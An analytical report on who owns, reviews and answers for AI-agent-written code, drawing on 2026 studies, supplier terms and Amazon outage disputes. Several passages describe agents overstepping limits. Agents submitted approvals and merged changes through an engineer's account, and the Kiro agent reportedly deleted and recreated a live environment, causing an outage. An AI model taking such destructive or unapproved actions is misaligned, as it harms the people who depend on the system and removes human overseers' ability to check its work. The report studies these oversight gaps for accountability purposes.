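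Even if weak ownership causes defects, diffusion of responsibility may not be the reason. Someone who has made one commit probably knows little about the code and may also care less about it. Counting commits can't separate these two effects. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023) found that developers with a marginal share took longer to resolve issues in low-quality code, which suggests unfamiliarity more than indifference. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, making someone the owner won't help much until she has learned the code.

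Strong ownership of every program would not have prevented the fault at the lens company either, because the change that added the pause button never touched the billing program. Even if the billing team had written every line of that program, its commit history would show no sign of the fault.

### When an agent makes half of the commits

Suppose a component has 100 commits. One engineer made 62 of them, a second made 30, and eight other people made one each. Twenty newcomers then each ask a coding agent for five changes, and the agent writes 100 more commits. The ownership figures now depend on who gets the credit:

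| | Before the agent | Credit goes to the agent | Credit goes to the newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top contributor's share | 62% | 50% (the agent) | 31% (the first engineer) |
| Contributors with at least 5% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Minor contributors | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| All contributors | 10 | 11 | 30 |

The component still looks quite strongly owned if the agent gets the credit, but it looks like the crowded Windows library with 78 contributors if the newcomers get it. The code is the same in both cases, so it must have the same faults. One could even count each of the agent's sessions as a separate contributor, because a new session doesn't automatically remember the last one. If each session made one commit, the component would then have 108 minor contributors.

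A manager can't tell from these figures whom to ask about the component. The first engineer's share has fallen from 62% to 31%, but she knows as much about the old code as she did. She may have read everything the agent added and understand the whole component, or she may not know that it has changed. The newcomers may understand the changes they asked for, or they may only have checked that the result seemed to work.

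Counting reviews would help distinguish some of these cases. If the first engineer was the only reviewer of the agent's 100 changes, she did at least 50% of the reviewing for the component's 200 changes. If the newcomers instead reviewed one another's changes, five each, each of them would have done 2.5% of the reviewing and, even with credit for the agent's commits, only 2.5% of the writing. That would put them in the group that Thongtanunam and colleagues associated with defects. But the engineer's review share would be the same if she had approved each change after ten seconds.

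Commit counts were always an imperfect measure of how well someone understood the code, but they were reasonable to use because, as Greiler and colleagues argued, an engineer has to know something about a file to change even a few lines of it. Someone who asks an AI agent to make the change doesn't need that knowledge. A high share of commits can now belong to a person who has never read the code, or to an agent that can't be held responsible for it.

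*Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that ownership and review both assume colleagues can question the author later, but an agent's session ends and leaves nobody to ask. A developer can ask a new session to explain the code, and current agents can often do this well. But unless someone kept a record of the original session, the new one has to infer why the code is the way it is.

### What happens to agent-written code later

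Studies from 2026 have begun to track agents' code after it is merged, and their results seem to conflict on who maintains it. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that when a merged change written by an agent later needed a fix, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time. People made 89% of the fixes to changes written by people. But *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* found that people made 83% of 1,543 later commits to AI-generated files, and agents made the rest.

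The two studies used different samples, and the first counted only fixes, while the second counted every later change. In the second, most changes to the AI-generated files were related to features. So agents may do much of the immediate repair work while people do most of the long-term development. For files that people had created, the human share of later commits was higher still, at 93%.

Who asked for the agent's fixes matters more for ownership than whose name is on them. If the original requester noticed the fault and set the agent to work on it, she is behaving like an owner, even though the history may show only the agent's name. If somebody else did, perhaps nobody has learned anything about the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* takes its result as partial reassurance that agents' code is maintained, but notes that experienced colleagues usually adopt code when a human owner leaves.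 An agent that writes a change and then repairs it leaves no such colleague behind. The paper also raises the question of what happens to the code when the supplier withdraws the model that wrote it.

There is no sign so far that agents' code needs unusually many repairs. In the maintenance study, corrective changes made up a smaller share of the work on AI-generated files than on human-written ones. The AI-generated files may have had fewer faults, or people may have found fewer of them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and measured code quality, later changes and reversals. On several measures, the five agents differed more from one another than agents did from people. Knowing which agent wrote a change may therefore help a project predict problems more than knowing only whether an agent wrote it.

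Ninety days would have been long enough to catch the lens company's fault, but a lack of owners may take longer to do damage. In the first few months, the requester probably still works there and remembers what she wanted. The harder test comes after she has left, when the code needs a change that the agent gets wrong. To measure how much ownership matters then, researchers would have to compare agent-written components that somebody understands with similar ones that nobody understands. They can't tell which are which from commit histories.

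## Who checks AI-written changes in practice?

Commit histories can't show who understands a component, but pull requests record who commented on, approved and merged each change. In 2026 several research groups used these records from public GitHub projects to find out who checks agents' work. Some found that people were reviewing more of it, while others found signs that reviewers were becoming less careful, though several of the groups used the same data.

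### Is the requester an author or a reviewer?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the pull requests of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026. Every project had at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and had received changes from both people and agents. The comparison really starts in about May 2025, because agents opened very few pull requests before then. For each merged change, the researchers noted which people had taken part in the review thread. They then worked out percentages for each project and averaged them:

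| People who took part in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the requester or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the engineer who requested the change counts as an independent reviewer, and someone other than the author reviewed 65.5% of agent-written changes, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is only a tool, the engineer is the author and her own review no longer counts, so the figure for agent-written changes falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible.

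Each definition suits a different kind of mistake. The lens company's engineer could have checked the agent's code for slips fairly independently, because she didn't write it. She was much less likely to notice anything missing from her four-sentence request, because a requester who overlooks something when writing a request will probably overlook it again when reading the result.

Counting the people who had some contact with the code may be more useful. Every human-written change has at least one, its author, even if nobody reviewed it. For 34.5% of agent-written changes, there is no sign that anyone read the code. A second person was involved in 48.0% of human-written changes and 25.4% of agent-written ones. Agent-written changes therefore do worse on both measures, however one classifies the person who requested them.

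### Fewer changes go unreviewed

Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, over half of agent-written changes reached the main code without any human review. By February 2026, this had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written changes. The share of projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% to 13%.

The 12% is calculated differently from the 34.5% in the table. The table covers the whole period and gives every project the same weight, while the 12% covers only the last month and pools all changes, so projects with more changes count for more. Suppose one project has two changes, both unreviewed, and another has 98, all reviewed. The average unreviewed share across the two projects is 50%, but only 2% of all changes are unreviewed.

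Requesters probably account for more of the improvement than their colleagues do. Agarwal et al. think most of it came from people reviewing changes that would previously have had no review, rather than from more people joining each review. Some of it may not reflect checking at all, because developers can often give an agent further instructions by commenting on its pull request, and a requester who does this takes part in the thread whether or not she has read the code.

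Projects also seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of their refactorings (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. Between 8% and 14% of human-written changes went unreviewed, whatever the type.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a judgement about risk. That seems partly reasonable, since a faulty test doesn't overcharge anyone by itself, but other reviewers rely on the tests. The lens company's tests left out payments, and reviewers on a project who rarely read its agents' tests could repeatedly miss the same kind of gap.

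More recent figures look worse. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents' activity on public GitHub, found no human reviewer on 44.3% of 230 merged agent-written pull requests from May and early June 2026, and on 54.5% of 268 from mid-July to mid-August. These samples are small, and a change in the mix of agents could easily explain the rise. In the earlier sample, the share with a human reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor.

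The figures may not contradict the 12%. If Amplifying doesn't count requesters as reviewers, the right comparison is with the first two rows of the table, which total 74.6% of agent-written changes, and 54.5% looks fairly good next to that.

### Reviews by AI and reviews that leave no trace

Many agent-written changes are reviewed only by AI systems. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a large public dataset of agents' work, to compare 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same projects, all of which had at least 100 stars. Of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, 57.6% had only AI reviews.

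The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 52.9%. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of all the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The reliance on AI reviewers therefore mostly reflects how these projects review pull requests in general, not just those written by agents.

People's role in the reviews differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, 8.1% of the agent-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 25.2% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues don't separate requesters from other people, so some of the human participation they found may have been requesters directing their own agents.

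A project's maintainer can read every line of a change, find nothing to object to and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count such a change as unreviewed because they can't distinguish it from one that nobody read. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) face the same difficulty in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, which studies code that AI both wrote and reviewed. They warn that people may have reviewed some of it too.

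For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues read the discussion and history of 364 merged agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. In 79.1% of them, the researchers saw neither revisions by the agent in response to reviewers' comments nor corrections by the reviewers themselves. Reviewers' comments led to revisions in 7.7%, reviewers made changes themselves in another 7.7%, and the rest were unclear.

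A missing feedback loop is weak evidence of careless review, since a careful reviewer who finds no faults doesn't start one. The figure also depends heavily on one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 167 of the 364 pull requests. Of those 167, 165 had no feedback loop, compared with 11 of 49 for GitHub's Copilot. Without Codex, the overall share with no feedback loop falls from 79% to 62%.

Agents may differ this much partly because of where people correct them. When an agent opens a pull request and a developer then asks for corrections, the review shows a feedback loop. It shows no sign of corrections the agent made in a private chat before the developer opened the pull request, though that developer may have checked the work just as thoroughly.

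Researchers also disagree about what counts as human review. Peralta and colleagues tried to exclude pull requests without human comments, which removed only 11% of their sample. Duma and colleagues found human participation in just 16% of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in their full sample. Both samples come from AIDev. Peralta's contains more popular projects, but that can hardly explain such a large difference, so the two groups must have counted different things.

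### Habituation, trust or workload?

Counting how many changes get a review doesn't show how good the reviews are. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether individual reviewers habituate, meaning they pay less attention to something after seeing it many times without harm. The study used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025.

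They sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten equal groups. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Comparing the two ends overstates the change for most reviewers. Between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

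Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have stopped paying attention, learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust, or had too much to review. They favour reduced attention combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. The researchers argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more changes but inspected them just as closely.

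But the number of comments depends on how many faults there are to find as well as how hard the reviewer looks. If agents make fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer will approve more and comment less. The study also measures approvals as a share of reviews rather than pull requests, which adds to the problem. If a reviewer comments on two drafts of a change and approves the third, 33% of her reviews are approvals. If the agent improves and needs only one correction, the figure rises to 50% even though her standards haven't changed.

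Yu and colleagues tried to rule out improving agents as an explanation. They estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for each reviewer, and found that approval was associated with experience and hardly at all with date. This is limited evidence, because a reviewer's experience increases as time passes, and half of these reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews, which is very little data for telling the two effects apart.

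Approvals rose from 30.7% of reviews of agents' work in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, approvals fell from 37.8% of reviews of human-written pull requests in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code.

This is also some evidence that workload isn't the whole explanation, since a rushed reviewer would probably cut corners on colleagues' work too. Workload may still have contributed. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, as one would expect if changes were piling up.

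*Who Finishes the Job?* gives some reason to doubt that agents' code deserved the extra trust. In the 6,774 merged agent-written changes it followed, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written changes in the same projects. If 10% of people's changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' would. The maintenance study's finding was more reassuring, with corrections making up a smaller share of later work on AI-generated files, but both results can be true because the studies measured different things.

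The changes that later needed fixing looked much like the others when people merged them, so reviewers had little to warn them. Agents could have improved throughout the period and still have been worse than people at the end of it. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* is more favourable, reporting early signs, such as how often developers undo changes, that agents may already match people's quality. Greptile sells an AI code reviewer, and its data come from 65,000 organisations, so its interests and its sample both differ from those of the academic studies.

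Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed this up by looking for signs of habituation in what reviewers wrote. They confirmed the rise in approval, but they used the same 400 reviewers, so this isn't independent evidence. In 10,104 comments, they measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the wording was, how much technical detail there was, and whether reviewers asked a question or called for an action. None of these measures declined steadily with experience. The comments didn't get shorter either, averaging 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last.

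Reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but their comments were about as detailed as before. This fits sensible trust slightly better than habituation, because one might expect a bored reviewer to write vaguer comments. The evidence is far from decisive, since a bored reviewer might also miss more faults but still write good comments about the ones she notices.

In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues also used a language model to compare the content of each reviewer's earlier and later comments. The comments differed by more than chance, but in a different way for each reviewer, perhaps because people had moved on to other parts of their projects. Where approvals and technical detail were related over time, approvals usually changed first. A company that watched for vague comments as an early sign of careless reviewing would therefore probably notice the problem too late.

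Laboratory experiments make it plausible that reviewers paid somewhat less attention, but these records show only that they approved more and commented less. The reviews date from the first seven months of 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. A reviewer in late 2026 may have much better reasons to trust an agent, and many more changes to review.

The finding is also compatible with the improved coverage that Agarwal and colleagues describe. They counted how many changes had any human reviewer, mostly after mid-2025, while Yu and colleagues studied people who were already reviewing before then. A project could easily have more of its changes reviewed but get less out of each review.

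### Agents that researchers can't see

These comparisons all rely on identifying which changes agents wrote. Researchers usually look for an agent's account name, a typical name for its working copy of the code, or a signature in the commit. These methods could miss many changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which examines changes to the files that set up servers and networks, includes 10,779 pull requests from disclosed agents and 27,842 from undisclosed ones. Those 27,842 would have made up 12% of the human group if the researchers had counted them as human-written.

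Projects merged 87.4% of changes from undisclosed agents, compared with 78.9% of human-written changes and 76.3% of changes from disclosed agents. Data on disclosed agents alone would suggest that projects accept agents' work slightly less often than people's. The merge rate for both groups of agents combined is 84%, which suggests that projects accept agents' work more often.

Even that comparison is misleading, because it combines different projects. Within the same project, and after adjusting for differences such as size, undisclosed agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, and disclosed agents' changes were 10 points less likely. Undisclosed agents must therefore be most active in projects that merge nearly everything. These figures cover merges, not reviews, but a comparison of review rates could be distorted in the same way if agents work mostly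 in projects where few people review anything.

Whether agent-written changes appear to get more or less discussion than human-written ones can also depend on the measure used. Agarwal and colleagues found that half of agent-written pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people. Both could be true if most agent-written changes get little discussion and a few get a great deal, as seems to have happened with the agent Devin.

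*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds don't necessarily mean better checking. People may have examined the AI-generated code more closely, or it may have had more faults to correct.

### Inside companies

The lens company's code wouldn't appear in any of these datasets. Public projects often depend on volunteers, who can ignore a change they don't have time for, while companies pay their reviewers and often require an approval before a merge. Companies also discuss changes in meetings and private messages that outside researchers can't see. Detailed company data are scarce, and most of what exists comes from firms describing their own work or selling tools for it.

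*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) gives the most detailed account of who checks AI-written changes. Manji leads a team of three engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps lenders analyse borrowers' finances. He analysed 786 pull requests that the team merged between July and October 2026, most of them written by AI agents, and compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of his agents' sessions. The figures below exclude routine updates by bots.

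Until late September, administrators could merge changes without a colleague's approval, and they usually did. Of 391 merges, 264 had no prior approval from anyone but the author. From 3 October, the approval rule applied to everyone. All 263 merges into the main code then had passing tests and approval from a second account, which a researcher looking only at the accounts would have counted as perfect compliance.

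But for 71 of the 263 changes, or 27%, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to agents, and he kept no record of which. Agents had also signed the code in 57 of the 71 changes, so in some cases one agent may have written the change and another decided to accept it. Agents also carried out or scheduled nearly all of the merges from his account.

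Public data understate how much checking people do when reading goes unrecorded, and overstate it when they include approvals like these. The overstatement may grow because, as Manji notes, GitHub's own AI reviewer has been able since September 2026 to give approvals that count towards the number a project requires.

The other 192 merges relied on the approvals of the two other engineers, who didn't necessarily read everything either. Manji asked both to rate, out of five, whether they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. One answered four. The other, who answered three, has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checks what they found and decides whether to approve. Both engineers work for Manji and knew he might quote them, so they may have rated themselves a little high.

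They agreed that their reviews added little when they only read the changed lines, but sometimes revealed a problem when they tested the change against something else, such as real data or extreme values. One engineer ran a test that had passed the automated checks and found that it failed three times out of five. The lens company could also have found its fault by testing against something outside the change.

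Larger companies report similar pressures but publish fewer details. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati write that the volume of code at Salesforce grew by about 30% as developers adopted AI tools, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Changes waited longer for review, but the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. The two engineers interpret this as a sign that reviewers had stopped engaging with these changes.

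That resembles the longer waits and fewer comments in the public data. But they give no figures for review time, and their article introduces a tool that Salesforce built to solve the problem. Other companies have large changes too. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* draws on data from more than 400 companies in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic has gone further in replacing human reviewers. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, says that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before the company introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Only humans could approve changes. Anthropic has since said that its daily merges grew more than tenfold, but it did not say over what period.

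By July, people had stopped reviewing some changes altogether. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two members of the team behind Anthropic's coding agent said that a named owner still reviews every change to the most critical parts of the product by hand, but that AI increasingly does the entire review for its outer layers. One agent, which works in the company's chat channels, was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests.

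The team spent more than six months getting there. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing certain files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch every problem in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull requests that caused it to a set of tests for future versions of the reviewer. This process differs from habituation because the team decided which code people would no longer read and had evidence for the decision. But that evidence includes only problems that somebody noticed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that AI review works.

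Agents' changes may also never be merged. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* describes data from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that 84.4% of manual pull requests merge within 30 days, compared with only 32.7% of AI ones. In the public projects, by contrast, the ag' changes that do merge usually merge faster than people's.

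Most studies of public projects cover only merged changes, so they miss the ones people left waiting. Leaving a doubtful change unmerged can be a form of checking, although people may not record why they did it. Among 353 rejected agent-written pull requests, Peralta and colleagues could find no reason for the decision in 33.1%, and only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent.

LinearB names unclear ownership of agents' work as one cause of the low merge rate. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were more willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if its scope was limited, somebody had tested it beyond the automated checks, and it was clear who would maintain the code after the merge. When nobody takes responsibility for an agent's change, reviewers may therefore be more likely to leave it waiting than to approve it without looking.

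## When shared work fails, can anyone tell who was responsible?

Reviewers who leave an ownerless change waiting may spare someone the harder problem of working out who was responsible after it does damage. Once a change has been merged and done damage, an investigator can consult the contract that divides responsibility between the AI system's supplier and its customer, and the code-hosting platform's record of who took each step. Ideally, the contract would show who had to check the change, and the record would show whether they did.

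### What suppliers' terms require

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The basic terms were much the same for every tool. Users receive whatever rights the supplier has in the output, but they are responsible for making sure it is correct and lawful. OpenAI, for example, requires users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

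Suppliers differ more in how they limit their own losses. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit requires users to compensate it for losses that result from their use, and Cursor requires users to defend it against certain claims. OpenAI gives enterprise customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

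Under terms like these, the lens company would probably recover little or nothing from its agent's supplier for the 2,300 wrongful charges. But the terms only divide liability between the two firms. The "user" in such a contract is normally the company as a whole, so the contract doesn't help an investigator decide between the engineer who requested the change and the colleague who approved it.

Treude argues that the terms treat delegating work as another way of using a tool. Under them, a developer who accepts one suggested line has the same responsibility as one whose agent edits nine files while she is in a meeting. This is defensible, since the customer decides how much to delegate and knows what the code is for. But it makes most sense when somebody is watching closely, and Treude doubts that it suits agents that act with little supervision. Developers may also see the terms only once,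 when they open an account.

### Duties without a matching record

Treude proposed connecting responsibility to particular steps in the work. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, took this up by comparing the contracts with the platforms' own documentation. They collected 121 items, including product documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), descriptions of GitHub's controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. They looked for five aspects of accountability:

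- authority, or who may act
- execution, or who acted and under whose name
- verification, or who has to check and whether anything holds up the work until they do
- consequence, or whether the provider or the user is responsible for the output
- record, or what trace of the event remains

Five of the seven providers explicitly make at least some users responsible for checking output, but Farrag and Saber found no page that described a record of anyone checking it. The documents they read do describe records of other actions, such as submitting a review or merging a change.

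The contracts don't cover individual events either. Five of the nine, including review and merge, never come up in the 18 policy documents, and words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company. An investigator can therefore learn that the user had to check the output, but not which step was supposed to count as the check.

Claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong. Other readers checked the documents and refuted five of eight such claims from the first round of analysis. Nobody formally tested the broader finding about records in the same way, although a second person reread the tools' documentation in full. The finding is still plausible, because a platform can detect that someone pressed a button but not that they understood what they were approving.

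Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has the clearest mismatch between its terms and its product. Under clause 1.4 of its terms, users are responsible for evaluating any suggestion and bear all the risks of using it. But Cursor also offers a product that evaluates pull requests for them. The customer sets a maximum risk level, and the software estimates the risk of each change and can approve those below the limit. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has found something that needs human attention, and it has extra safeguards for changes to the approval policy. Otherwise, a change rated below the limit can be approved without any person having looked at it.

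On an ordinary reading of the contract, there is no contradiction here, because someone responsible for evaluating code remains responsible if she hands the job to somebody else, or even to software from the company that wrote the contract. Farrag and Saber don't dispute this. They object that the platform stores the same kind of approval whether a person or the software made the judgement, so nobody can tell from the record how the customer carried out its duty. Somebody could answer for the customer's choice of risk limit, but only if the company knows who made it and why.

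GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes code and opens pull requests, but the AI section of its terms for individual users never mentions agents. That section covers AI features that generate "output", which the user must review, test and validate before use. The provision that comes closest to covering agents concerns machine accounts, whose owners are ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

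GitHub's terms give large business customers even less guidance. Since March 2026, those terms have mentioned agents, but only ones that customers build or install themselves. Farrag and Saber searched for 21 words and phrases that express a duty to check output. They found nine in the individual terms, but no explicit duty to check in the three main documents for large customers. Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms each contain six of the 21, so the fact that commercial law already covers such duties doesn't fully explain why lawyers would leave them out of business contracts.

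The researchers acknowledge that a duty can exist even when no clause states it. GitHub's customers may have such a duty under general law or under related Microsoft terms that the study did not collect.

### Who may merge an agent's work

The tools differ on whether a person must be involved before an agent's change merges. GitHub and Claude Code can require a person's involvement, Cursor lets an agent give the approval, and Devin only offers advice.

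| Tool | What the documentation requires before a merge |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | A person must review and merge the change, because the agent can't approve or merge its own pull request |
| Claude Code | In "auto mode", the tool blocks the merge of a change no human has approved until a person overrides the block; outside that mode, it only advises review |
| Cursor | An agent may approve changes below a risk level that the customer sets |
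| Devin | Human review is a recommendation |

Even the strict rules can be bypassed. GitHub's Copilot app lets a user tell an AI session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow. GitHub also moved closer to Cursor's position when it recently decided to let its AI reviewer's approvals count.

Farrag and Saber list 15 mechanisms across the tools and GitHub that can block work until it is checked. Customers can leave 13 of them off, turn them off or let someone bypass them. The default setting is undocumented for nine of the 15. To find out whether anyone had to check a change, an investigator therefore needs to know how the company had set up its tools when the change was made, as well as what the supplier offers.

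Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee that they review the work. By default, automated workflows don't run on a Copilot agent's pull request until a person with the right permissions clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the workflows will run after the click even if they haven't.

### What an approval proves

The lens company's record showed when the colleague approved the change but not what he had read. An approval record may not even show whether a person was involved. GitHub's audit log, a searchable history of actions in an organisation, has a marker for AI agents. However, Cursor's automations run under the account of the user who set them up, unless the team moves them to a shared account. Farrag and Saber found no indication that GitHub would mark the automations' actions as an agent's. Manji's team in London had the same problem when agents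 submitted approvals through his account.

The code a reviewer approved may also differ from the code that merged. A developer can set a pull request to merge automatically once it has enough approvals and its tests pass. If someone with the right permissions then adds more code, the earlier approval can still count, unless the project has switched on a rule that cancels approvals after new changes. A reviewer can therefore be on record as approving lines written after his review.

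It is usually easy to find out who approved a change on GitHub, though much harder to find out what the approval meant. The pull request's page labels each review as an approval, a comment or a request for changes, which is how Yu and colleagues could count approvals, and the page normally lasts as long as the project does. So Farrag and Saber seem to overstate the problem when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed it. The audit log is no help by then, because GitHub keeps it for 180 days, and even before that its entry for a submitted review doesn't show whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented.

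Long before coding agents, only a small share of code review comments at Microsoft concerned defects. Farrag and Saber cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments there and found that 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. In 2015, Czerwonka and colleagues reported that about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects, and half or more concerned ease of maintenance. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that over 80% of changes needed at most one round of revision, and that 70% were merged within a day of being sent for review.

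These findings suggest that many reviewers spent much of their effort on whether the code was clear and easy to maintain. They don't show that the reviewers were careless, since comments about defects may be rare because defects are rare. An investigator who treats an old approval as proof that the code worked may be reading more into it than the reviewer intended.

A platform can't easily record whether someone has read something, because a reviewer can tick a box marked "I have read this" without reading it. Reviewers can leave better evidence of other kinds of checking. If the lens company's colleague had written that he paused a test customer and ran the monthly billing, someone else could have repeated the test.

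### Two versions of Amazon's outages

Farrag and Saber studied documents, so they have no example of a dispute that depended on a missing record. Two public disputes about Amazon's outages show how hard it is for outsiders to assign responsibility from competing summaries, though the company may have excellent records that it hasn't published.

The earlier dispute concerns a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, these people said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention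 and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Somebody had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and Amazon said this could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about it. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

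The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The agent may have been able to delete the environment because somebody had given it permissions it should not have had. If so, the permissions and the agent's decision both caused the interruption, since correcting either would have prevented it. Amazon doesn't identify in its statement who set up the role or asked for the change, or say whether anyone looked at the plan. Calling it "user error" blames a person without explaining why one person's mistake was enough, and that person could be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

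Amazon and the Financial Times also disagreed about the number of incidents. The newspaper reported a second one at AWS, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cited a briefing note for a meeting about recent failures on Amazon's shopping site. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

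The site had gone down for nearly six hours that month, after what Amazon called an erroneous "software code deployment". But the note did not specify which incidents the meeting would discuss, so it doesn't show that AI caused that outage. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and that somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

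Amazon gave a different account, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), it specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

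| March 2026 incidents | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the changes | Not identified | Not identified |
| Who wrote them | Engineers, with help from AI in some cases | No AI-written code, though one engineer followed an AI tool's advice |
| Who checked them | Not identified | Not identified |
| Who approved them | Not identified, but senior engineers would have to in future | Not identified, and no new rule for engineers using AI |
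| What was to blame | AI-assisted changes, among other factors | For the incident involving AI, user error and systems that let it spread |

According to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*, customers saw incorrect delivery times on 2 March, which led to nearly 120,000 lost orders. An internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. This may be the incident that Amazon traced to the wiki, but Amazon didn't say when that incident happened. If it is, Amazon publicly described the cause as unrelated to AI even though its internal review had listed an AI tool as a primary contributor.

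That statement is hard to follow even on its own, because Amazon also said the engineer had acted on an AI tool's advice. Presumably Amazon meant that the engineer should have checked the advice, and that better controls would have contained the mistake. Both may be true. But somebody also wrote the wiki page, somebody decided the tool could draw on it, and somebody may have been responsible for keeping it up to date. Each of them may have contributed to the outage without knowing that the engineer would ask the tool for advice.

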